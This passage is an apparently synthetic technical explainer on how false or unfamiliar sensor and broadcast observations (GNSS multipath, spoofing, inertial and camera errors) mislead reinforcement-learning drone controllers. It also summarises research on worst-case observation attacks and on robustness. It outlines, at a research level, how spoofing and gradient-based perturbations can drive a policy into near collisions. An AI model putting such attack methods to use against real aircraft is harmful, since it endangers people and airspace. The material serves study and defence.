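# Adversarial and out-of-distribution observations in reinforcement-learning drone controllers

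## What a learned drone controller does and what it observes

A reinforcement-learning drone controller is a neural network that has learned to fly, or to handle part of a flight, by trial and error, usually in simulation. Between one and several hundred times a second, it receives a list of numbers describing the aircraft and its surroundings and returns a command. The numbers come from satellite navigation, onboard cameras and other sensors, and radio messages from other aircraft. Any of them can be wrong. For example, a satellite signal reflected off a tall building can shift the reported position by tens of metres, and an attacker can shift it on purpose. The network has no other information about the world, so it acts on a false number as it would on a true one. Researchers study how badly the aircraft can then fly, and to what extent better training, mathematical proof, and error detection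 and correction in flight can limit the damage.

### Learning from reward

One example of such a system is the simulated delivery drone in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026; UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). The drone is modelled on Amazon's MK30 and cruises at 20 m/s along a fixed route about 10 km long, which crosses another route and later merges with it. It cannot leave its route, so it can avoid other traffic only by changing speed.

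The *state* is the true situation at one moment. It consists of the position, heading, speed, distance left to fly and last command of the drone and each of up to five neighbours. The *observation* is the information the controller receives about the state. The two are identical in an error-free simulation, but in flight the controller has only the observation, which may differ from the state. The *action* is one of three commands: slow down by 2.57 m/s (five knots), hold speed, or speed up by the same amount. The *policy* is the trained function that takes an observation and gives a probability for each action.

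After every one-second step, the simulator gives the drone a score, the *reward*. For each neighbour within 500 m, it deducts an amount that rises from 0 at 500 m to 0.08 just outside 100 m. At 100 m or closer, it deducts a further 1. It also deducts a very small amount for changing speed. The simulator calculates the reward from the aircraft's true positions even when it gives the policy false ones, because collisions depend on where the aircraft actually are.

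One step's reward is a poor guide to action, because speeding up may cost nothing now and cause a close encounter half a minute later. Training therefore aims at the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, which Zongo and colleagues set to 0.99. At this setting, a penalty that comes 30 seconds later counts for about 74% as much, and one that comes 100 seconds later for about 37%. A *critic*, or value function, learns to estimate this sum from a given state. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic estimated, and less likely when they turn out worse. The drone needs only the policy in flight, not the critic.

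Two training algorithms recur in the drone literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Zongo and colleagues used, learns from fresh batches of the policy's own experience. It removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction (20% in their case) in one update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a policy that outputs a single action on a continuous scale. It learns from stored experience by moving the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly.

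Training ran for two million steps in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. New drones entered each route at random, at least 30 seconds apart, and all of them shared one policy while each acted on its own observation. The range and frequency of the observations that a policy meets in this way make up its *training distribution*. A policy that trains only on accurate observations is a *nominal policy*. It can be very good at its job: Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, worked with a nominal policy that almost never lets two drones come too close, in traffic of about 65 aircraft per run, as long as the reported positions are right. (GNSS is the general name for satellite navigation systems, of which GPS is one.)

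### Stabilising, steering and keeping apart

A policy may do any of three jobs. It may stabilise the aircraft, adjusting the motors many times a second to keep it in the air at the right tilt. It may steer the aircraft to a goal and around obstacles, or it may keep the aircraft apart from other traffic. Much of the research called "flight control" concerns steering and separation, and leaves stabilisation to a conventional autopilot.

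*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose neural network both stabilises it and steers it through the gates of the course. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. It could not avoid other drones, though, and came only third in the race where four flew at once. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a higher-level policy that requests a tilt and heading 100 times a second. A conventional controller works out the motor speeds, partly because this narrows the gap between simulated and real flight.

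In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025), the policy steers a drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), by setting three parameters of a path planner rather than choosing the direction of flight itself. The planner bends the route to the goal around a moving obstacle as a stream bends around a rock. The delivery drone of Zongo and colleagues belongs to the separation group because its policy issues a speed and the ordinary flight controller carries it out.

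The harm a false observation can do depends on the controller's job. If the delivery drone receives a wrong position for a neighbour, the likely harm is that it flies at the wrong speed at a bad moment, but it will not lose its balance. On the racing drone, an error in the estimate of its own position directly affects the motor commands. Bahnam and colleagues found that such errors in the camera-based position estimate occasionally caused real crashes. Their simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not model these errors accurately.

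### One observation, entry by entry

Panda and Guo's observation is short enough to write out in full:

$$\{P_{\text{goal}} - P_{\text{UAV}},\; P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{UAV}},\; v_{\text{obs}}\}$$

The first entry in the observation is the goal's position relative to the drone. The second is the relative position of the nearest moving obstacle, which may be another drone, and the third is that obstacle's velocity. In three dimensions, the three entries total nine numbers.

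The drone's own position affects where both the goal and the obstacle appear. If its receiver places it 60 m too far east, both appear 60 m too far west. An error in the obstacle's reported position shifts only the obstacle. If the reported positions of both aircraft are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the gap between them is correct but the goal appears in the wrong place. Neither this observation nor Zongo and colleagues' larger one includes how reliable any of the numbers is, so a policy that sees one time step at a time cannot learn to discount a position that comes from a poor signal.

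Other designs use different observations. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), the policy observes only the aircraft that will reach the next bottleneck before its own. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) trains a drone with PPO to stay clear of crewed aircraft whose pilots navigate by eye, and adds risk warnings and a record of recent avoidance manoeuvres to the drone's observations.

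The traffic entries usually arrive by radio. Panda and Guo's drone receives the obstacle's position through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), in which an aircraft regularly transmits its own position and velocity. Zongo and colleagues assume Remote ID, a similar broadcast from small drones that serves as an electronic number plate. In both systems the position normally comes from the sender's own GNSS receiver, and this reliance on the sender's navigation is why ADS-B is called "dependent". Radar gives airliners an independent check, but Zongo and colleagues point out that small drones have no equivalent. A faulty receiver therefore gives a wrong position to its own aircraft and to every neighbour within range. Interference across a whole district can make every row of the observation wrong at once.

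Cameras are one alternative, and some drones carry very good ones. In *Cloud-Coordinated, Collision-Free*, Clark explains why the American manufacturer Skydio did not rely on them to avoid other drones. Skydio's drones can see each other, but the company tuned their vision and planning for stationary objects. Avoiding a branch at 20 m/s is much easier than avoiding another drone flying at the same speed.

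### Layers of conflict management, and the near miss

Panda and Guo, following the International Civil Aviation Organization, list three layers of air traffic safeguards. In strategic conflict management, planners arrange routes and times before take-off so that flights do not meet. Separation provision, or *tactical separation*, keeps aircraft apart during the flight by changing their speed, heading or height. Collision avoidance is the last-moment manoeuvre once separation has failed.

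Planning alone could in principle keep aircraft apart, but *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), on urban air mobility, argues that this would be too inefficient because the plan has to leave room for every delay. It therefore adds tactical manoeuvres during flight. Skydio cannot rely on planning alone because its pilots may take manual control at any moment, and no flight plan filed in advance can allow for that. Most learned policies that handle traffic work in the tactical layer.

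The usual measure of their failure is the *near mid-air collision*, or NMAC. Zongo and Wei count one whenever two drones pass within 100 m of each other horizontally, with no vertical threshold because the simulated drones move on a flat map. In crewed aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration counts an incident as an NMAC when aircraft come within 500 feet (152 m) of each other, or when a pilot or crew member reports a collision hazard. Engineers who test collision-avoidance systems for crewed aircraft commonly count an NMAC only when aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet (30 m) apart vertically at the same time.

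An NMAC in these simulations is not a crash, although Zongo and colleagues call NMAC counts "collision rates". Two delivery drones that miss by 90 m are in no immediate danger of colliding. But a 100 m margin can be too small when positions are unreliable. If two receivers each err by 60 m, in opposite directions along the line between the aircraft, drones that appear to be 130 m apart may be 10 m apart.

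Rewards often use the same threshold. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets*, an NMAC subtracts one point from the policy's reward and removes both aircraft from the simulation. The penalty also includes a second threshold, the loss of "well clear" (the distance aircraft should normally keep from each other).

### Unfamiliar observations and hostile ones

An observation is *out-of-distribution* when it is absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. It is *adversarial* when it is false and somebody has chosen it to make the policy act badly. An observation can have either property without the other, because the first depends on the training distribution and the second on truth and intent. People often confuse the two.

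Suppose a light aeroplane strays across the delivery drone's route at 60 m/s and broadcasts its position correctly. Nobody is attacking the drone, and all the data it receives is accurate. But no aircraft in training flew faster than 36 m/s, so the observation is out-of-distribution and the policy's response is unpredictable.

Suppose an attacker makes a neighbour 120 m ahead appear to be 180 m ahead. The neighbour still appears to be on its route and moving at an ordinary speed. Training included thousands of similar scenes, and the policy may well have learned that they are harmless. The observation is adversarial but familiar, and nothing in that observation alone shows that the distance is false.

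An observation can be both adversarial and out-of-distribution when the attacker makes larger changes. Zongo and colleagues compute a worst-case observation that changes the entries together, by up to 60 m along each horizontal axis, 2 m/s in speed and 5° in heading. Such limits on how much an analysis allows the adversary to change are called the *perturbation budget*. A position change that large can make the drone appear well to the side of its route, where no drone flew in training. Ordinary receiver noise of a metre or so also makes the observation false, but it is neither adversarial nor out-of-distribution.

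Panda and Guo apply "out-of-distribution" to the critic's values rather than to the observations, and ask how far an attack shifts those values from the ones the policy normally produces.

### Who flies under a learned policy today

No drone is publicly known to fly routinely in civil airspace under a reinforcement-learned policy. The evidence is limited because companies disclose very little about their software, even when they describe their aircraft in detail.

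Skydio is the most open about how it manages traffic between drones. Clark writes that its deployed system gives each drone a priority score by a fixed rule, and that drones with lower priority stop to let the others pass. No learned policy makes this decision. The system has resolved more than 10,000 potential conflicts, about one for every 3.5 hours of flight. It is less clear whether Skydio uses reinforcement learning for steering. Its job advertisement *PhD Autonomy Engineer Intern* is for an intern to "develop and deploy reinforcement learning" and test it every week on real drones, but it doesn't specify whether the aircraft that customers buy use any. Skydio has also described an earlier neural-network pilot, which learned by imitating the company's own motion planner rather than by reinforcement learning.

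Zipline, the delivery company, makes nearly 5,000 flights a day. In Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, a 2026 podcast interview, its head of systems engineering and safety says that the aircraft share their positions, detect coming conflicts and coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Neither he nor the chief executive explains how the software reaches that decision, and the interview doesn't mention reinforcement learning. Google's sister company Wing and Amazon also operate large fleets. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards* reports almost half a million deliveries for Wing and about 16,000 for Amazon. It is unclear whether Wing, Amazon or the Chinese manufacturer DJI uses a reinforcement-learned policy anywhere in its flight software.

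Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere and used a learned controller to navigate them in its normal operations. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports a 39-day test over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours, in which the learned controller kept balloons near their target more often than the old software did and used less power. Loon added a separate safety layer around the network. Navigating a balloon that can only go up or down is very different from flying a drone in city traffic. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) is closer to the present problem and reports a flight demonstration of learned conflict avoidance on a full-size Cessna Caravan.

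## How false observations reach the controller

Few of the numbers in a policy's observation come straight from a sensor. Flight software usually merges satellite positions, inertial measurements and other readings into one estimate of the aircraft's position, speed and tilt. The standard tool is a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the aircraft's next position from its last one and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. Small random errors mostly cancel out, but a persistent error keeps pushing the estimate the same way, so the estimate ends up wrong too. The positions of neighbouring drones arrive separately by radio, and some policies take camera images directly.

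An error in any of these channels does more harm if it is large, if it lasts, and if the observation still looks normal.

### Satellite positions between tall buildings

A GNSS receiver works out its position from its distances to several satellites, which it measures using the travel time of their signals. Engineers call each measured distance a *pseudorange* because it includes the receiver's clock error. Buildings make some of these distances too long. McGraw, Groves and Ashman, in *Robust Positioning in the Presence of Multipath and NLOS GNSS Signals*, describe two ways this happens. In non-line-of-sight reception, a building blocks the direct signal and only a reflection reaches the receiver. In multipath interference, reflections arrive along with the direct signal and distort the measurement. Together, these effects are the main source of satellite positioning error in dense cities.

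Zongo and colleagues put these urban errors at 10–60 m and base their adversary's 60 m limit on this range. They cite two studies for the range. Both collected data from a car that drove eight laps through the centre of Columbus, Ohio, with an antenna on its roof, but they measured different things.

Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons*, studied the errors in 21,205 measurements of the distance to a satellite. When the satellite was in direct view, the errors clustered around zero. When a building hid it, most errors lay between −25 m and 100 m, with a long tail of overestimated distances. Errors of 20–60 m were notably more common on streets with taller buildings. Streets with similarly tall buildings on both sides were several times more likely to produce errors of tens of metres than streets where one side was taller.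 A 60 m error in one distance can shift the aircraft's estimated position by more or less than 60 m, because accurate distances to other satellites can dilute the error and a poor spread of satellites across the sky can magnify it.

Gutierrez, Gilabert and colleagues calculated positions along a city route in *Multipath Mitigation via Clustering for Position Estimation Refinement in Urban Environments*. On the most built-up part of the route, the average horizontal error was 18.5 m when the software used every satellite it received. Over the whole route, 95% of positions were within 45.5 m of their true locations, and the worst was 206 m away. So 60 m is a reasonable figure for a large error in a city, though most errors are smaller and some are much larger.

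The figures probably overstate the error for a drone above the rooftops, which has a wider view of the sky than a car. They apply better to a drone that descends between buildings to make a delivery. They also come from satellite measurements alone, with no inertial sensors to smooth the result. Gutierrez and colleagues sharply reduced the average error on the built-up stretch, to 2.4 m, by using a three-dimensional city model to discard hidden satellites and then looking for agreement among the rest, but the worst error was still 58 m. Their method took about six seconds per position, while the delivery drone's policy acts every second.

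These errors can last. When Peretic and colleagues' car stopped in traffic, its receiver stayed locked on to a reflected signal from one satellite, and the measured distance to that satellite remained about 75 m too long. A hovering drone could have the same problem. Kalman filters normally assume that errors average out to zero, and reflected signals break that assumption. Receivers can find a faulty measurement by comparing it with those from other satellites, but this works poorly when buildings affect several at once.

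### Spoofed positions

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and most carry no proof of origin. Engineers have known about this weakness since at least the early 1990s (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025). It allows jamming, which drowns out the real signals so that the receiver loses its position, and spoofing, which replaces them with fake ones so that the receiver reports a false position.

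The loss of a position is easy to notice because it leaves a gap in the data, which a spoofed position does not. Many consumer drones respond to the loss by switching to a fail-safe flight mode. A learned policy, however, still needs a number in every entry of its observation. If the software fills the gap with the last known position, that entry falls another 20 m behind the true position every second at the delivery drone's cruising speed.

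The best-known field demonstration took place in 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Drone Hack* that false GPS signals made a small helicopter drone's receiver show it rising straight up, so the drone descended to correct the apparent climb. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the drone as unprotected and the conditions as ideal, and says the manufacturer explained that the drone's mode for flying without GPS was switched off. The test showed that an attacker can take over a drone this way, but it is poor evidence of how often an attack would work on a well-protected aircraft.

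Zongo and colleagues give a success rate of 5–40% for spoofing in the field, again citing two studies, but neither clearly supports it. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (*An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, 2022) tested popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber rather than in the field. The drones were vulnerable, but full control of their movements required careful adjustment in real time. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, 2014) analyse how an attacker can capture a drone and report a field test that achieved rudimentary control. Neither study's abstract gives a success rate, and it is unclear how many attempts the 5–40% is based on or what counted as a success.

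Whether an attack succeeds depends on how success is defined. Steering a drone to a chosen place is difficult, but an attacker who fails to do so may still have made the receiver report a false position. That alone can be enough to make a separation policy choose the wrong speed.

In Zongo and colleagues' simulations, the corruption rate is the fixed probability that each one-second observation is false. A successful spoofing attack makes nearly every observation false until it ends, and a failed one may leave them all correct. The attack success rate therefore cannot be used as the corruption rate. If 40% of attacks succeed, the policy does not face a 40% corruption rate in each attack.

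### How one receiver falsifies the traffic picture

A drone that relies on broadcasts has two positions to get right for each neighbour: its own and the neighbour's. If aircraft $i$ is truly at $p_i$ and its receiver has an error $e_i$, it reports $p_i + e_i$. The apparent gap between aircraft $i$ and aircraft $j$ is then

$$(p_j - p_i) + (e_j - e_i)$$

The first bracket is the true gap, and the second is the difference between the two receivers' errors. The errors affect the apparent gap only through this difference. In Zongo and colleagues' simulation, the 60 m limit applies to each horizontal axis separately, so one position can be off by up to 85 m diagonally. Two such errors in opposite directions can change the apparent gap by 170 m, more than the 100 m that defines an NMAC.

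An error in one drone's receiver also misleads the other drone. If drone A's receiver gives a false position and drone B's gives a correct one, each drone broadcasts its position to the other, so both calculate the gap from the same two positions and get the same wrong answer. If the gap looks safe, neither drone slows down, and neither can find the error by comparing distances with the other.

Zongo and colleagues' training algorithm instead decides separately for each drone whether its next observation will be false, then alters each entry in whatever direction lowers the critic's estimate. This is harsher than reality in one way, because a single faulty receiver could not make A's position appear different to each of its neighbours. It is more lenient in another, because a real error in A's broadcast would mislead both drones in a pair at once. With the algorithm's corruption rate at 25%,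 both receive false observations in only about 6% of time steps, so one of them can often avoid the conflict alone.

The effect of interference across a wide area depends on how the errors differ between drones. Reflections may shift the position estimates of two drones on neighbouring streets in different directions, because the buildings around them block different satellites. An attack could also shift many receivers in a coordinated way. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) proposes spoofing a wide area rather than a single aircraft. If every reported position moved by the same 60 m, the calculated distances between the drones would still be correct, but their positions relative to buildings and any aircraft outside the area would be wrong. If all the receivers reported the same false point, drones hundreds of metres apart would appear to be in the same place.

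Broadcasts can also be wrong when every receiver is working correctly. A message that arrives one second late puts a neighbour 20 m behind its true position at cruising speed, and up to 36 m behind at the delivery drone's top speed. A lost message may remove the neighbour from the observation, making the airspace look empty. Zongo and colleagues do not model delayed or lost messages. Somebody could also transmit positions for an aircraft that doesn't exist.

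### Tilt, heading and movement over the ground

The aircraft's inertial sensors are the gyroscope, which measures rotation, and the accelerometer, which measures changes in speed. Vibration and temperature can disturb both. The magnetometer is an electronic compass, and steel structures or power cables can pull its reading away from north. An attacker can also interfere with all three sensors.

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives sizes and durations for such errors, used in attacks on a simulated four-rotor drone whose learned policy issues position and tilt commands. These values are test settings, not field measurements.

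| Sensor | Size of error | Pattern | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 1–20 m | Drift | 60 s |
| Gyroscope | 1–90° | Oscillation | 60 s |
| Accelerometer | 0.5–1 m/s² | Oscillation | 30 s |
| Magnetometer | 10–90° | Random | 60 s |
| Optical flow | 0.1–0.5 m/s | Random | 30 s |

How an error varies over time matters as much as its size. A constant acceleration error of 1 m/s², left uncorrected for 30 seconds, would throw off the estimated speed by 30 m/s and the estimated position by 450 m. An oscillating error of the same size would mostly cancel out. The GPS range is smaller partly because the task is different. A 20 m error can make a drone miss a precise target point, but it would barely affect separation on an open route.

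Gyroscope errors take effect fastest. Widely used autopilots control tilt from rapid gyroscope readings and correct their position estimate with much slower GNSS updates. A false rotation reading therefore changes the motor commands immediately, and the aircraft has already begun to move wrongly by the time the error is visible in its position. This is mainly a danger to a policy that stabilises the aircraft directly.

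Heading errors are less obvious, but they can also distort position forecasts. If a neighbour flying at 20 m/s reports a heading that is 5° wrong, the limit in Zongo and colleagues' simulation, its forecast position 30 seconds ahead will be about 52 m off to one side. A speed error of 2 m/s, also their limit, produces a 60 m error over the same time. Zongo and Wei instead assume that headings are always correct, because they come from the magnetometer and inertial sensors rather than from GNSS. That is reasonable for an attack on satellite navigation alone, but it excludes the magnetometer errors of 10° or more that Dash and colleagues test.

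Optical flow measures movement over the ground by comparing successive images from a downward-facing camera. It can fail over moving water or vegetation, and over smooth surfaces with nothing to track. It also depends on the height measurement, because the same apparent movement means a higher speed when the ground is farther away. If a range sensor reports 5 m when the true height is 10 m, the calculated speed is half the real one. Rain and fog can cause such errors by reflecting a laser pulse before it reaches the ground. The false height may look normal on its own and be implausible only when compared with the other sensors' readings.

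### Camera images and projected patterns

A displayed pattern can also mislead a drone that stabilises itself by optical flow. The university slides *Drones security and Privacy* explain that such a drone will follow features projected on to the ground. If the features slide to the left, the drone's software calculates that the drone has drifted to the right, and corrects by moving left. Dash and colleagues cite *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) for this kind of attack. Optical flow of this sort is a conventional calculation, so the weakness doesn't depend on a neural network.

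Changes too small for a person to notice can also greatly alter the output of neural networks that read camera images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Marcello, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Tian and colleagues of DroNet, a network that estimates a steering angle and the probability of a collision from each image. DroNet was trained by supervised learning on labelled images, not by reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues altered images digitally and could change the collision probability from 0 to 1, or the reverse. A drone that slows down as this probability rises would then stop for no reason or fly on towards an obstacle.

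When the attack aimed to change the output by at least 0.1, it succeeded on every image and altered the image by about 6% of its overall magnitude. When it aimed for a change of at least 1, equivalent to completely reversing the collision estimate, it succeeded on 89% of images but altered them by about 25%. Alterations that large are much more likely to be noticed.

The results also came from stored images rather than flights. The adversary could set each pixel exactly and spend about seven seconds on each image, which is far too long for live video. A printed pattern covers only part of the view, and its size, angle and lighting change as the drone approaches. Tian and colleagues left physical tests to future work. Scoring images one at a time can't show whether a drone would recover when the next image was clean, or whether one bad turn would lead to worse ones.

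Camera errors can occur without an attacker, and they occasionally caused Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone to crash. The drone's network received a position calculated from the images rather than the images themselves, so the errors reached it as a few ordinary-looking numbers.

### Jumps, offsets, drift and noise

Suppose the delivery drone is cruising at 20 m/s when its reported position jumps 60 m ahead. It appears to have covered 80 m in one second, although its top speed is 36 m/s. Comparing two consecutive positions would expose the error, but a policy that receives only the current observation cannot make that comparison.

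If the error then stays at 60 m, it becomes a *constant offset*. The reported position moves at the right speed and in the right direction, so the drone's recent motion no longer reveals the error. A receiver that starts up with the offset already present never shows a jump.

*Slow drift* avoids the jump from the beginning. An error that grows from zero to 60 m over a minute adds just 1 m/s to the apparent speed. Zongo and colleagues describe spoofing attacks of this kind, in which the false position first matches the true one and then moves away slowly enough to remain physically plausible. Dash and colleagues simulate two versions. In the first, the error grows at a steady rate $r$ from a starting value $f_0$:

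$$f(t) = f_0 + rt$$

In the second, it rises by a fixed amount at regular intervals. A step smaller than the receiver's normal noise is hard to see in any single reading.

*Random noise* changes independently from one reading to the next, so averaging removes much of it. Averaging nine readings of a fixed position reduces the typical error to about a third of that of a single reading. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset, and it only delays the error caused by a drift.

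The two main separation studies corrupt observations in different patterns, and neither imposes a slow drift. In Zongo and colleagues' simulation, each observation is independently either accurate or as wrong as the limits allow, so false positions tend to come in short bursts. At a corruption rate of 35%, the chance that ten given observations in a row are all false is about 1 in 36,000, whereas a spoofing attack or a reflection can easily last ten seconds. Zongo and Wei make every observation wrong by a fixed fraction of the worst case. At a setting of 50%, positions are off by up to 30 m along each axis at every step, and the errors make neighbours look farther away and approaching aircraft look as if they are moving away. This is closer to a lasting offset, although the direction of the error can change as the aircraft move.

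## Why a policy fails on observations it was not trained on

A false position causes harm only when the policy acts on it. The harm depends on which action the policy chooses and how that action affects the aircraft at its true position. Some failures come from the neural network, which may respond erratically to inputs unlike its training data. Others would occur in any controller that received only the same false data.

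### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard mathematical model of this problem. It adds an adversary to the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. At each step the adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, the perturbation budget. The policy chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$.

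Two older, similar models don't describe an adversary that alters observations. In a *robust* decision process, the adversary changes the physics, such as the aircraft's mass, but the policy still observes the true state. In a *partially observable* one, the policy has incomplete information, but the probability of each observation is fixed in advance, so an adversary can't choose the worst one. Researchers still use the state-adversarial model, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its robustness bounds within it.

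Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, as a critic would estimate it. The adversary wants the false observation whose resulting action has the lowest value in the true state:

$$\hat s^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big)$$

The true state $s$ stays in the first position because the aircraft is really in that state. The false observation matters only through the action $\pi(\hat s)$ that it triggers. If the policy outputs probabilities, as the delivery drone's does, the adversary minimises the average value over the three speed commands.

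Attacks commonly choose the observation with the lowest value, $V(\hat s)$, because PPO learns $V$ and not $Q$. Zongo and colleagues do this for their closed-form adversary. Zhang and colleagues object that $V(\hat s)$ measures how bad the false situation is, when what matters is how bad the resulting action is in the real one. For a drone, the two can conflict. The observation with the lowest value may show a neighbour almost on top of the drone, which then slows down, often harmlessly, whereas an observation that leads to a collision is more likely to look safe.

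### Searching for the worst observation

Nobody can try every false observation, but a neural network makes the search easier. Its *gradient* shows how much the value would rise or fall if each entry of the observation changed slightly. The gradient-sign method calculates this once and shifts every entry by its full budget in the direction that lowers the value. It assumes that the slope at the starting point holds across the whole budget, which is often wrong. The repeated form takes smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls any entry that has gone too far back inside the budget (the *projection*):

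$$\hat s_{k+1} = \text{proj}_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s_k - \eta\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\hat s_k} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s_k)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat s_0 = s$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. A single step as large as the budget gives the gradient-sign method.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) showed that adversarial changes to observations disrupt policies trained to play Atari games. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found these changes about ten times as effective as random noise.

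A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Zhang and colleagues trained nominal PPO policies for simulated robots and compared several kinds of error within the same budget. They reported average total rewards over 50 episodes.

| Simulated robot | No error | Random error | Error guided by the training critic | Most damaging error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 734 |
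| Walker (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 884 |

On the walker and the humanoid, the search that used the training critic and the $V(\hat s)$ shortcut did no more harm than random noise. More effective searches used a new critic trained for the purpose, and some also looked for the largest change in the action. The most damaging search cut the reward by 77% to 83%, depending on the robot.

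These searches treat each time step separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that planning a whole sequence of false observations against a fixed policy is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Earlier attacks made two simulated walking robots stop. An adversary trained this way, without access to the network's internals, made them walk backwards.

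### A 150 m gap that appears to be 234 m

An example in one dimension shows how little the network itself may have to do with the failure. One delivery drone follows another along a straight route. The rear drone flies at 20 m/s and the front one at 10 m/s, so the 150 m gap between them closes at 10 m/s. Now shift each reported position 42 m away from the other drone, well inside Zongo and colleagues' 60 m limit. The gap appears to be

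$$150 + 42 + 42 = 234 \text{ m}$$

The shifts are constant, so the observed closing speed is still the correct 10 m/s. The drones will reach the 100 m limit in (150 − 100)/10 = 5 seconds, but the observation implies (234 − 100)/10 = 13.4 seconds.

The rear drone can slow by 2.57 m/s each second, so it needs about four seconds to stop closing on the other drone, and the gap shrinks by another 15 m in that time. To stay more than 100 m away, it must start slowing within three seconds. Based on the false positions, it would appear to have eleven seconds. If it waited that long, it would end up 25 m from the other drone while its observation showed 109 m.

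A trained policy would probably slow down sooner, because its reward penalises any gap below 500 m. But nothing in the observation indicates that the next three seconds are critical. A 234 m gap closing at 10 m/s is ordinary, and the policy may be responding to it correctly.

If the shifts went the other way, the gap would appear to be 66 m and the drone would brake for an NMAC that had not happened. Braking wastes time and may delay a drone behind it, but it's much less dangerous.

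### Bad extrapolation, inflated values and growing errors

Other failures come from what the network learned. Training corrects a network's outputs only for the observations it includes, so for any other observation the output is whatever the fitted function happens to give. Many networks, including Zongo and colleagues' critic, consist of straight-line pieces, and beyond the training data they continue along the slope of the last piece. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this dependence on familiar data and sensitivity to small changes in the input among the main weaknesses of deep networks.

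Unfamiliar observations can disrupt policies with small, accurate inputs as well as those that use camera images. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) describes this failure in a policy that received only 12 numbers, all accurate. A simulated robot carried two boxes to a cart while a simulated person moved about on the far side of a road that neither could cross. The person could not interfere, and their position was irrelevant to the task. During the robot's training, the person took random steps and rarely reached the edge of the map. Lim and Soh then trained the person to lower the robot's score. The person learned to loiter near the edge, and the robot froze. Average scores fell by up to 126%, which is possible because each wasted step carried a small penalty and the total could go below zero.

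When Lim and Soh retrained the robot with a person who took longer walks and covered more of the map, the effect disappeared. They suspect that the wider coverage taught the robot the right response everywhere, but they did not test this. They also warn that such coverage may not be achievable in more complicated settings.

A critic can extrapolate badly too, and its overestimates are more dangerous than its underestimates. DDPG trains the policy to choose actions the critic rates highly, so the policy favours any action the critic overrates. Bad results soon correct the estimate in states the policy visits often, but the error can last to the end of training in states it rarely visits. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) attribute unsafe behaviour in drones given false positions to overestimated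 values. Their training method is meant to keep the critic's temporal-difference errors consistent as the attacks grow stronger.

Panda and colleagues describe the overestimation as a symptom of "catastrophic forgetting", which normally means that a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. A policy with fixed weights keeps its skills in flight but applies them to a situation that doesn't match its training. Since the drone can fly without its critic, inflated values do harm during training, by shaping the policy, unless the flight software also uses the critic to judge the policy's actions.

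Small errors can also grow over many steps. Each wrong speed command leaves the drone slightly out of place, and the next decision starts from there. The drone may also reach situations that were rare in training, where the network is less reliable. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues puts an upper limit on the total loss. It takes the largest change that the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities and multiplies it by

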